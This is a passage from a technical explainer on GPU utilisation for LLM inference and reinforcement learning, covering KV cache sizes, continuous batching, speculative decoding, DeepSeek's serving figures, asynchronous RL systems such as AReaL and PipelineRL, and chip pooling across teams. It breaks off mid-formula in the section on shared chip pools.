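Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 328 KB per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. After loading the 70 GB of parameters, an H100 has 10 GB left, which is enough for three such conversations instead of 300.

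Eight H100s that share the model have 570 GB left, enough for about 217 conversations. But they also have to read the cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the shortest possible time for one step of decode:

shortest step = (bytes of parameters + bytes of cache) / memory bandwidth

With 200 conversations, the eight chips read 70 GB of parameters and 524 GB of cache at every step. This takes 22 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 2, so MFU is about 8%. A larger batch would hardly raise MFU, because each added conversation has its own cache that the chips must read.

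*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) shows that arithmetic intensity no longer depends on batch size when conversations are long. For Llama 3 70B with a 16-bit cache, it approaches 8 operations per byte, while an H100 needs 295 to reach its 16-bit peak.

### Continuous batching and paged memory

A simple server starts a group of requests together and waits for the longest answer to finish before starting the next group. Suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 4,000 tokens, but it produces only 1,600. With continuous batching, the server removes finished requests after every step and admits new ones. If enough requests are waiting, all four places stay full, and the server produces 2.5 times as many tokens in the same 1,000 steps. The gain is smaller when answers have similar lengths.

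The drawback is more frequent scheduling. An ordinary processor collects the results of each step and arranges the next batch, and the GPU may wait while it does so. DeepSeek's serving software, DeepInfer, prepares the next batch while the GPU is still working on the current one, according to Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, a Chinese technical report from October 2026. When Red Hat tuned a speech recognition model for an industry benchmark, this kind of overlap raised throughput by 12.8%, after a better batch size had already raised it by 40%.

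Servers also need memory for answers of unknown length. The simplest method is to reserve one continuous block for each answer, large enough for the longest answer allowed. If the limit is 8,000 tokens and the average answer is 2,000, three-quarters of the reserved memory stays empty on average.

Paged memory avoids this by dividing the cache into small blocks, for example of 16 tokens each. The server assigns a block only when a conversation needs it, and a table records where the blocks are. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes such block tables as the basis of modern cache managers. Each conversation now wastes space for at most 15 tokens, so about four times as many conversations fit in memory. But the attention kernel has to look up scattered blocks, and the server can run out of memory if many conversations grow at once. It must then pause some of them.

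### Reusing shared prefixes

Many requests begin with text the model has already processed. A chatbot resends the whole conversation with every new message, and an agent on a long task resends its instructions and all its earlier steps. If the server has kept the cache for that text, it only needs to run prefill on the new text. The beginning has to match exactly, because the cached numbers for a token depend on all the tokens before it.

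In February 2025, 56.3% of the input tokens that DeepSeek received were already in its cache. In a sample from December 2026, the share was 97.2%, with an average input of about 98,000 tokens, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. At that rate, only about 2,700 tokens in an average request need prefill.

Storing and moving the cache can take a lot of storage and bandwidth. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache of a 100,000-token conversation takes about 52 GB. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) points out that loading so much data from outside the GPU can make bandwidth the bottleneck in prefill too. DeepSeek keeps caches for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots. This takes about 100 PiB (113 million GB) of storage, which DeepInfer reads at up to 10 TiB per second, according to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, a Chinese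 news report.

### Smaller caches

Model designers can also shrink the cache. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each query head had its own keys and values. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, goes further by compressing the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers per layer. The server stores only that list.

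Zhao and colleagues compare the first three models in the table, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the figure for the fourth.

| Model | Method | Cache per token | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query attention | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query attention | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compression, sharing between layers, 4-bit storage | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB |

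The last figure leaves out a small extra cache for the most recent tokens, which does not grow with the conversation. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much cache per token as V4.1-Flash.

V4.1-Flash also needs less arithmetic in prefill. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take most of their keys and values from the output of the 20th layer, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

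Unlike better batching, these methods change the model, so developers have to choose them before training. They may also reduce quality, though DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from storing the cache in 4 bits.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to produce several tokens per read of the parameters. It works in rounds:

1. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens.
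2. The main model checks all of them in a single pass, much as it would process a short prompt.
3. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely the two models considered it. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 50% and the main model 40%, the chance of acceptance is 40/50, or 80%. If the main model considered the token at least as likely as the draft model did, it always accepts.
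4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement token itself. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token.

The acceptance rule ensures that the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had written it alone. Suppose the main model accepts each token with a probability of 80% if it accepted the ones before. With five draft tokens, a round produces 3.7 tokens on average. The single user on the H100 could then receive up to 177 tokens per second instead of 48, before accounting for the time spent drafting.

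In this example the main model does the arithmetic for six tokens to produce 3.7. The extra arithmetic matters little when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but in a very large batch it takes capacity away from other users. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that speculative decoding made DeepSeek V4 slower on AMD's MI355X chips at the highest throughputs, because arithmetic had become the bottleneck. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* argues that decode is memory-bound "everywhere that matters", but its calculation is for Llama 3 70B, whose cache is far larger than DeepSeek V4's.

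DeepSeek's method, DSpark, estimates how likely each draft token is to pass the check, and it checks fewer doubtful tokens when the servers are busy. The number of tokens per round also depends on how predictable the text is. In offline tests with a small model, *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.6 tokens per round on mathematics and 3.5 in open-ended chat.

On live traffic with the smaller version of DeepSeek V4, DSpark made answers 60–85% faster for each user than DeepSeek's previous system, which drafted only one token at a time, at the same total throughput. Most of this gain probably comes from longer and better drafts, since DeepSeek says checking selectively adds only 4–7% more throughput on V4.1-Flash, according to Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*.

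### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same chips handle both phases, new prompts interrupt the answers in progress. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a prompt of 20,000 tokens keeps an H100 busy for at least 1.4 seconds. Every other user on that chip, who would normally receive a token every few hundredths of a second, has to wait. The server can shorten the pauses by cutting the prompt into pieces, but the two phases still compete for the chip.

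Large operators therefore run prefill and decode on separate machines. The prefill machine processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to a decode machine, which generates the answer. Operators can then choose the batch size, layout and even chip type separately for each phase. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that in tests of DeepSeek-R1 on NVIDIA chips, separating the phases produced more tokens per chip than single-server setups at almost all speeds. On AMD's MI355X it helped only with large batches and slow output, probably because the software was immature.

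Separating prefill from decode also makes it practical to spread a large model's experts across many chips during decode, so that each expert receives tokens from many users. DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary 8-chip servers and decode on groups of 64 to 128 chips. The network between the chips then limits how fast the model can generate tokens. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with links of 50 gigabytes per second, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user. NVLink racks, with links 18 times as fast, would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200.

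These systems are only worthwhile at large scale. The smallest setup that DeepSeek considers efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode. In *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov explain from their experience at the internet company Cloudflare that operators also need more complex software to direct requests. If users suddenly send longer prompts or request longer answers, one group of machines may be overloaded while the other is idle, so DeepSeek's system automatically shifts capacity between them.

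### Throughput or speed

An operator can produce more tokens in total by making each user wait longer for theirs. The table shows this for the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, assuming 8,000-token conversations and no limit other than memory bandwidth. The last two columns assume a cache as small as DeepSeek-V3's.

| Users at once | Tokens/s per user (328 KB cache) | Total tokens/s | Tokens/s per user (70 KB cache) | Total tokens/s |
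|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 369 | 380 | 380 |
| 16 | 239 | 3,800 | 339 | 5,400 |
| 64 | 113 | 7,200 | 253 | 16,200 |
| 200 | 45 | 9,000 | 147 | 29,400 |

With the larger cache, going from 64 to 200 users raises total throughput by only a quarter and cuts each user's speed by more than half. The smaller cache improves both total throughput and speed per user.

Measurements show an even steeper trade-off. The research firm SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that, in one tested configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced each GPU's output by about 97%, from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Some companies now sell fast modes at a higher price.

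At very high speeds, memory bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle. On eight B200s, memory bandwidth would allow about 3,000 tokens per second for one user of the model GLM-5 in 4-bit form, but the fastest result with conventional software was 256. Decode normally runs as thousands of small kernels, and much of the time is spent starting them and waiting for them to finish.

TileRT, a newer program, combines the whole decode phase into one permanent kernel. It reached 494 tokens per second in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with a bandwidth limit of about 1,500. But it serves only one request at a time on each eight-chip server, and engineers have to adapt it to each new model.

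### DeepSeek's published figures

Few companies publish data on how efficiently they serve users. DeepSeek released figures for 24 hours in February 2025, when it was serving DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 on H800 chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* and Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reproduce them:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Servers in use, with 8 chips each | 227 on average, 278 at the peak |
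| Input tokens | 608 billion, 56.3% of them from the cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Input per prefill server | 73,700 tokens/s, including cached ones |
| Output per decode server | 14,800 tokens/s |
| Speed for each user | 20–22 tokens/s |
| Average context behind each output token | 4,989 tokens |

Dividing the daily totals by the rates per server gives about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which together match the reported average of 227. Each decode server generated about 700 answers at once, or 88 per chip. At 70 KB per token, their caches took up about 31 GB of each chip's 80 GB. If the cache per token had been as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, they would have taken up about 227 GB per chip.

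The figures also allow a rough estimate of MFU. If each token takes two operations per active parameter, with 37 billion active parameters, a decode chip did about 137 trillion useful operations per second, or 7% of its 8-bit peak. A prefill chip did about 300 trillion, or 15%, excluding cached tokens. Neither estimate includes the operations used for attention.

Engineers outside DeepSeek have come close to these results. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source system on 96 H100s that processed 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second per server. The test prompts were only 2,000 tokens long, which makes decode easier than in DeepSeek's traffic.

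At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's servers cost about $87,000 for the day. If the company had charged R1's prices for every token, its revenue would have been $562,000, or $13 per GPU-hour, and its theoretical profit would have been 545% of the cost.

By October 2026, DeepSeek reported that one cluster was handling 155 trillion tokens a day, 200 times as many as in the 2025 sample, and earning the equivalent of $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices. But the reports do not give the cluster's size, and most of the tokens probably came from the cache. The model, chips and prices had also changed.

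The December sample allows a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek ran the same model, V4.1-Flash, on two types of chip and valued the output at the same prices. Huawei's Ascend 950DT generated 138 tokens per second for each user and produced output worth 118 yuan per chip-hour. An unnamed competitor, which HK01 says the industry believes is NVIDIA's B200 or GB200, generated 239 tokens per second for each user and produced output worth 318 yuan per chip-hour. The Huawei chip's hourly output was therefore worth about 37% as much.

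### Better software on the same chips

Benchmarks that test the same hardware repeatedly can isolate the effect of software. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX measures how many tokens each chip produces when each user is served at a given speed, and SemiAnalysis updates the results as engineers improve the software. The table combines results from Patel and colleagues, Shan and colleagues and PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*.

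| Chip | Model | Period | Change in tokens per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 – February 2026 | None |
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 – February 2026 | Up to 2× |
| MI355X | DeepSeek-R1 | December 2025 – January 2026 | Up to 2× |
| B200 | DeepSeek V4 | April – June 2026 | 1.7× |
| GB300 | DeepSeek V4 | April – June 2026 | 2.1× to 2.6× |
| MI355X | DeepSeek V4 | April – May 2026 | 110× |

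The 110-fold gain is large mainly because the starting point was so low. When DeepSeek V4 came out, AMD's software could barely run it. Each chip produced 20 tokens per second, which is about 2 trillion useful operations per second, or under 0.1% of a B200's 16-bit peak. Twenty-six days later, each chip produced 2,256 tokens per second.

SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes such gains as utilisation recovered by better software. This is mostly right, but AMD's engineers also switched the experts from 8-bit to 4-bit parameters, so the chip has less data to read.

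The H200's results did not change in four months because its mature software was already close to what the hardware allows for this workload. The larger gains came on newer chips or soon after a new model appeared. As with FlashAttention, much of the software work restores efficiency lost when the chip or model changes.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark with results twice a year, shows similar gains. *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* gives the output of each GB300 chip in tokens per second for two rounds about six months apart:

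| Model and test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with limits on waiting time | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8× |
| DeepSeek-R1, without limits | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with limits | 170 | 259 | 1.5× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without limits | 224 | 271 | 1.2× |

Both models gained more in the test with time limits. These limits reduced DeepSeek-R1's throughput by half in September 2025, but by only 18% in April 2026. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving less capacity idle while serving users quickly. The older, dense Llama model gained less than DeepSeek-R1.

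NVIDIA chose the software settings for its own entries, but NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* notes that partners' submissions confirmed the improvement. In September 2026, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reported that software had brought a further gain of up to 1.6 times. Multiplying this by the earlier 2.8-times gain would probably overstate the total, since each figure is the best result of its round and the two may come from different tests.

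Both benchmarks also keep the chips supplied with requests, whereas real services have quiet hours and rarely used models. InferenceX's standard test uses separate requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. SemiAnalysis has since built a test from recorded sessions of coding agents, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. In a typical session, a server could take up to 99% of the input from its cache, so performance on this test depends much more on how well the system stores and moves cached data.

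## Reinforcement learning: waiting between generating and learning

Reinforcement learning combines the two workloads described so far. The model writes answers, as it does when serving users, and then trains on them. Developers use this method after the main training run, mostly on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming.

### One training step

A typical step uses 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 2,048 attempts in all. Engineers call each attempt a rollout.

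1. The generating chips load the current parameters, and the model writes the rollouts.
2. A grader scores each one. It may compare the answer with a known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests.
3. The system compares each score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts earn a score of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below.
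4. The training chips run the forward and backward passes over the rollouts. They adjust the parameters so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.
5. The system copies the new parameters to the generating chips, and the next step begins.

In a synchronous system, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. The same chips often switch between generating and learning. Generation usually takes longer than learning because decode is slow. Across the workloads *TAILROLL* (2026) measured, generation took 50–76% of each step.

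### The longest rollout

Suppose the rollouts in a batch average 8,000 tokens and the longest has 32,000. If the model generates each one at 50 tokens per second, the average rollout takes 160 seconds and the longest takes 640. A chip that started with 64 rollouts uses each of its 64 batch places for an average of only a quarter of the 640 seconds, so three-quarters of its generation capacity is idle.

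Continuous batching avoids this waste in a chatbot service because new requests fill the empty places. In synchronous reinforcement learning, no new requests arrive until the model update finishes. But the remaining rollouts speed up as the batch shrinks, because the chip has less cache to read, so the real loss is somewhat smaller than three-quarters.

In *TAILROLL*'s workloads, the generating chips were idle for 17–57% of the generation phase. This share is lower than in the example partly because a chip with a single unfinished rollout still counts as busy. *BubbleSpec* (2026) also counts the empty places on busy chips and puts the loss at over 60% in some cases.

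Adding chips barely speeds up generation, because each chip handles fewer rollouts but the longest one takes about as long as before. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found in *PipelineRL* that an H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model generates almost twice as many tokens per second when its batch doubles, up to about 128 rollouts. Two chips with 32 rollouts each are therefore hardly faster than one chip with 64.

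The simplest way to keep the chips busy is to generate enough rollouts at once for several updates. The model changes with every update, so later updates use rollouts from an older version of it. With 32 updates per round, the last one uses rollouts from a model 31 updates old. In Piché and colleagues' experiments, 32 was the most that worked, and training with 64 diverged.

### Carrying unfinished rollouts over

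Partial rollouts avoid the wait for the longest attempt:

1. The system starts more rollouts than the next update needs.
2. When enough of them have finished, it pauses the rest and saves their tokens.
3. The training chips update the model.
4. The new model continues the saved rollouts from where they stopped.

If each generation phase in the example lasts 160 seconds, the 32,000-token rollout takes four phases to finish, without delaying other work. But a different version of the model writes each quarter of it. *APRIL* (2025) tested such a system and reports that about 40% of the rollouts in each step contained text from earlier versions.

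*LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The method suits systems that generate and train on the same chips, and recent models such as the one in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) still use it.

Comparing attempts at the same problem adds another delay, because the system needs the scores of all 16 attempts to calculate their average. *APRIL* keeps finished attempts in a buffer until the others are ready. DeepSeek at one point started a new problem only after all the attempts at an earlier one had finished, so single long attempts held up new work, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

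### Generating and learning at the same time

Asynchronous systems go further by running generation and training at the same time. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group with two pools of chips. One pool generates rollouts, which a grading service scores and queues. The other takes a batch from the queue whenever one is ready, updates the model and sends out the new parameters. The generating chips pause only to load the new parameters, then continue their unfinished rollouts.

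A controller limits how old the data can get by not starting new rollouts too far ahead of training. With batches of 1,000 and a limit of four updates, it can start at most 15,000 rollouts in total before the eleventh update. Fu and colleagues used a limit of four for programming and eight for mathematics.

Separate pools for generation and training save time by keeping the generating chips' batches full. Piché and colleagues calculated that, in a cluster of 128 H100s, 44 chips with full batches would generate 92% as many tokens per second as all 128 with batches that gradually empty, leaving 84 free for training. Without fuller batches, splitting the chips would save no time. If a step needs 60 chip-hours of generation and 40 of training, 100 chips that take turns finish in 36 + 24 = 60 minutes, and pools of 60 and 40 also take 60 minutes.

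The pools are hard to size because the workload changes. *Libra* (2026) describes agent training in which the average rollout grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the model learned, and generation gradually became slower than training. A split that was right at the start would later have left training chips idle.

Developers can avoid the problem by having one pool of GPUs alternate between generating and learning, and carry over paused rollouts. DeepSeek does this for nearly all its reinforcement learning. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that such a system was about twice as fast as a synchronous one and needed fewer GPUs than a design with two pools.

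Frequent updates also require copying the model quickly to the generating chips. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so copying it over a single link of 50 GB per second would take 16 seconds. In Wu and colleagues' system at Meta, each training chip sends its part of the model directly to the memory of the generating chips that need it. Copying took 2.3 seconds for the 405-billion-parameter model and 1.2 seconds for one with 70 billion. OpenRLHF, an open-source system, took 112 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. Moonshot updates the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in under 30 seconds, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's notes on the model.

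After an update, the KV cache of an unfinished rollout is out of date because the old parameters produced it. AReaL recomputes the cache, while PipelineRL keeps it to save time. In a test, keeping the old cache made the model's output only slightly less similar to the fully updated model's.

A developer who accepts older data can do the copying less often. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this makes it easier to spread reinforcement learning over several data centres.

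### Why outdated data biases learning

The update rule assumes that the current model wrote the rollouts. Suppose an old model used method A in 20% of its attempts at a problem, while the current model would use it in 40%. Method A then appears half as often in the old model's data as it should, so the update gives too little weight to the results of using it.

The standard correction multiplies each rollout's effect by a factor:

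correction factor = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

Rollouts that use method A are weighted by 40/20 = 2, and those that use B by 60/80 = 0.75. A then makes up 0.2 × 2 = 40% of the weighted total, as it should.

Long rollouts make the correction unstable, because the factor for a whole rollout is the product of the factors for its tokens. If the current model is 0.1% more likely to write each of 8,000 tokens, the product is about 3,000, and this one rollout would outweigh the rest of the batch. Engineers therefore usually give each token its own factor and cap it. Piché and colleagues used a cap of 5, and Wu and colleagues recommend one between 2 and 10. This leaves some bias but makes training much more stable.

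Uneven factors also reduce how much the model can learn from a batch. Piché and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

effective share = (sum of factors)² / (number of factors × sum of squared factors)

Four samples with equal factors have an effective share of 100%. With factors of 3, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the share falls to 43%, so the four samples are worth fewer than two fresh ones. In PipelineRL, the oldest tokens were older than in any of the conventional runs, but most of the others were much fresher, and the effective share was about as high as when the conventional method made only eight updates per round.

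AReaL changes another part of the update as well. PPO, a common training algorithm, limits how far one update can move the model from the version that wrote the data. If that version is old, the limit pulls the model back towards its former self. Fu and colleagues measure the distance from the latest version instead, and correct for the age of the data separately. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with these scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

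| Maximum age of the data, in training steps | Standard PPO | AReaL's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With AReaL's version of PPO, using data up to eight steps old lowered the score by at most one point, but removing the limit lowered it by five. The team ran each setting only once, and chance probably explains why standard PPO did worse at a limit of 4 than at 8 or 16. Overall, the results show fairly clearly that corrections make moderately old data usable, but very old data still hurts performance.

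Newer methods treat data differently according to its age. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time spent generating a rollout from the time the rollout then spends in the queue. Rejecting some of the most outdated rollouts gave better results on mathematics than using them all, and kept most of the speed advantage. *Stale but Stable* (2026) keeps all the data but allows smaller changes for tokens whose probability has shifted most since the model generated them.

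Even fresh data can be slightly wrong, because generation and training use different software. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that if the two round 8-bit numbers differently, they assign different probabilities to the same token, which can destabilise learning. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may also choose different experts. DeepSeek records which experts were chosen during generation and uses the same ones in training.

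*WAR* (2026) notes that some teams stay synchronous because it makes training more stable and errors easier to reproduce. *BubbleSpec* uses the resulting idle time by having chips that finish early generate drafts for the next batch with the old model. After the update, the new model checks these drafts by speculative decoding, so it still determines every token.

### Measured gains

The table compares three asynchronous systems with synchronous ones on the same number of chips.

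| System | Model size and chips | Speed-up | Quality compared with synchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 1.5 billion, 128 H800s | 2.8× | 42.2 against 42.0 on AIME 2024 |
| AReaL | 32 billion, 384 H800s | 1.6× | 61.0 against 61.2 on a programming test |
| PipelineRL | 7 billion, 128 H100s | About 2× | Same reward in about half the time |
| LlamaRL | 8 billion, 256 H100s | 2.5× | Similar on mathematics tests |
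| LlamaRL | 405 billion, 1,024 H100s | 10.7× | Not compared |

AReaL's speed-ups are relative to a synchronous version of the same software. Its speed-ups over verl, a faster synchronous system, are smaller, at 2.3 times for the small model and 1.5 times for the large one.

Piché and colleagues estimated the speed of their synchronous baseline partly from tests on fewer chips. Their final model did about as well as Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same base model, after training on a quarter fewer rollouts. It scored 84.6% against about 82% on one mathematics test and 19.8% against about 20% on AIME 2024.

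LlamaRL's 10.7-fold gain combines several changes. The synchronous system spread each copy of the 405-billion-parameter model over 64 chips and took 636 seconds per step:

| Setup | Seconds per step | Further gain |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 64 chips per copy | 636 | – |
| Asynchronous, 32 chips per copy | 241 | 2.6× |
| Asynchronous, 16 chips per copy | 101 | 2.4× |
| 8 chips per copy for generation, in 8-bit arithmetic | 60 | 1.7× |

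Separating generation from training made the smaller groups possible, because a chip no longer needs memory for both. But the baseline was weak, because a synchronous system can also use different layouts for the two jobs, as verl does. Meta compared the quality of the results only for the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether the largest model learned as much per step.

The choice of asynchronous method can also affect how good the model eventually becomes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared PipelineRL's method with one that generates data for several updates in advance. PipelineRL learned faster and approached a higher performance ceiling as compute increased. Limits of four and eight updates worked equally well.

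A developer moving from a decent synchronous system to an asynchronous one can therefore reasonably expect a gain of about 1.5 to 3 times. *TAILROLL* found that chips in asynchronous systems can still sit idle while the system collects a batch.

### Agents that wait for their tools

An agent's rollout alternates between writing and acting. A coding agent might write 200 tokens in 4 seconds and then wait 30 seconds for a test suite. If the server reserved the agent's place in the batch, that place would be idle 88% of the time. The server can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but it needs 8.5 rollouts in progress to keep each place busy. It also has to store each waiting rollout's KV cache or recompute it later.

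Each rollout also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent can run programs safely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, reports that as more rollouts ran at once, work outside the model left the generating chips underused. The team moved much of this work from one central program to many separate ones, and let the sandboxes, generating chips and training chips be expanded independently.

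Software failures can also corrupt the training data. If a sandbox crashes and the grader scores the attempt zero, the model learns to avoid a solution that may have been correct. The K2-Horizon team therefore separates crashes from genuine failures before training.

Moonshot trained *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on agent tasks of up to a million tokens. Rollouts that long span many updates, so the system has to preserve the state of both the rollout and its sandbox. The training used 51 million sandboxes, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The sandboxes did most of the waiting in these tasks. *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* says that an agent can spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model. Moonshot's software therefore pauses idle sandboxes to free their resources. It can pause one in under 100 milliseconds and resume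 it in under 50, according to the trade publication Open Source For You.

When agent tasks are long, generation can take up most of the time. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Generation took 81.8% of the time even with four times as many GPUs as training, so it used about 18 times as much chip-time. If the two ran in parallel on separate pools, about 95% of the chips would have to generate rollouts to keep either pool from waiting for the other.

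The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that interleaves generation and training across large numbers of sandboxes. This scheduling reduced the cost of each rollout by a factor of 2.8.

### Grok 4's sixfold gain

xAI made the best-known efficiency claim for reinforcement learning when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It said that new "infrastructure and algorithmic work" had made training six times more compute-efficient, and that it had run reinforcement learning on its 200,000-GPU cluster at the scale of pretraining (*Grok 4*, 2025).

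The sixfold gain combines better utilisation with better algorithms, and xAI published no breakdown. Utilisation could have doubled while the algorithms became three times as efficient, or the reverse. xAI also did not say what it was comparing with. Asynchronous training alone would probably not explain a sixfold gain unless the earlier system was unusually slow.

It is also unclear whether xAI's compute figure already includes the sixfold gain. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, in The Information, reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If that means ten times the chip-hours, the gain made them equivalent to 60 times Grok 3's chip-hours. If the tenfold figure already includes the gain, chip-hours rose by only about two-thirds.

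Outside estimates cannot settle this. Epoch AI's *grok 4 training resources* estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, equal to 51 days on 200,000 chips, but this figure depends on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up from Grok 3. A sixfold improvement also does not imply high utilisation, since xAI's reported MFU was still only about 11% the following spring.

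## Sharing a pool of chips among jobs, teams and companies

The techniques described so far help a job use its chips well. Operators also lose capacity when no job is using a chip. This can happen because a team has reserved the chip for later, or because the free chips are too few or too scattered for the next job in the queue. Sharing chips more widely recovers some of this capacity by raising the allocation rate, the share of working chips assigned to a job.

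### Why chips stand idle between jobs

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies six months of work on 155,410 chips shared by 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba. High-priority jobs, which include nearly all online services and most training, occupied only 68% of the chips on average, despite high demand. The data exclude the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

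Some chips sat idle because departments reserved extra capacity for busy hours and machine failures, then left much of it unused the rest of the time.

Another was fragmentation. If a job takes two of a server's eight chips, the other six cannot run a job that needs a whole server. Ten such servers have 60 free chips but cannot run even one such job. A server can also run out of ordinary processors, which prepare the data, while some of its GPUs are still free.

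Large jobs are even harder to place because they work best when all their chips connect to the same network switch. At Alibaba, keeping a job under one switch raised the bandwidth for combining gradients by 27%. The free H20 chips could have run 15 jobs of 256 chips if location did not matter, but only four if each job had to fit under one switch. The free A100s could have run three such jobs without that restriction and none with it.

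Chips also sit unused while a distributed job waits for all the chips it needs. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, must assign them all at once. If it assigned them a few at a time, two jobs that each needed 600 chips on a cluster of 1,000 could end up with 500 each and wait forever for the rest.

Alibaba reduces fragmentation by moving running jobs onto fewer servers. Its software starts a new copy of the job on another server before stopping the old one, so users notice no interruption. In a replay of two months of data, this reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2%. The software cannot remove them all, partly because departments have marked 40% of tasks as too important to move.

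For racks of 72 linked chips, NVIDIA recommends dividing large jobs into blocks of 16 servers with four chips each, which leaves two of a rack's 18 servers for small jobs. In a simulated cluster of 5,000 servers, the scheduler came within about 1% of the highest possible occupancy. A large run like Beam's, which used 64 chips per rack, therefore doesn't have to leave the other eight idle if there are enough small jobs to fill them.

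### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose 16 teams each need 1,000 chips on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of demand from its average) of 500. To have enough chips about 98% of the time, assuming demand follows a bell curve, a team might buy 2,000, which is two standard deviations above its average. If every team does this, together they own 32,000 chips and use 16,000 on average, or 50%.

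Now suppose they share one pool, and the demand of each team is independent of the others. Average demand is still 16,000 chips, but one team's busy week often coincides with another's quiet one. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of teams:

standard deviation of total demand = 500 × √16 = 2,000

With the same margin of two standard deviations, the teams need 20,000 chips instead of 32,000, and average use rises from 50% to 80%. The pool would run short about 2% of the time, whereas with separate chips at least one of the 16 teams would be short about 31% of the time, even though others had chips to spare.

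The gain shrinks if the teams tend to be busy at the same time. For n teams, each with standard deviation σ, and a correlation of ρ between the demand of any two, the formula becomes:

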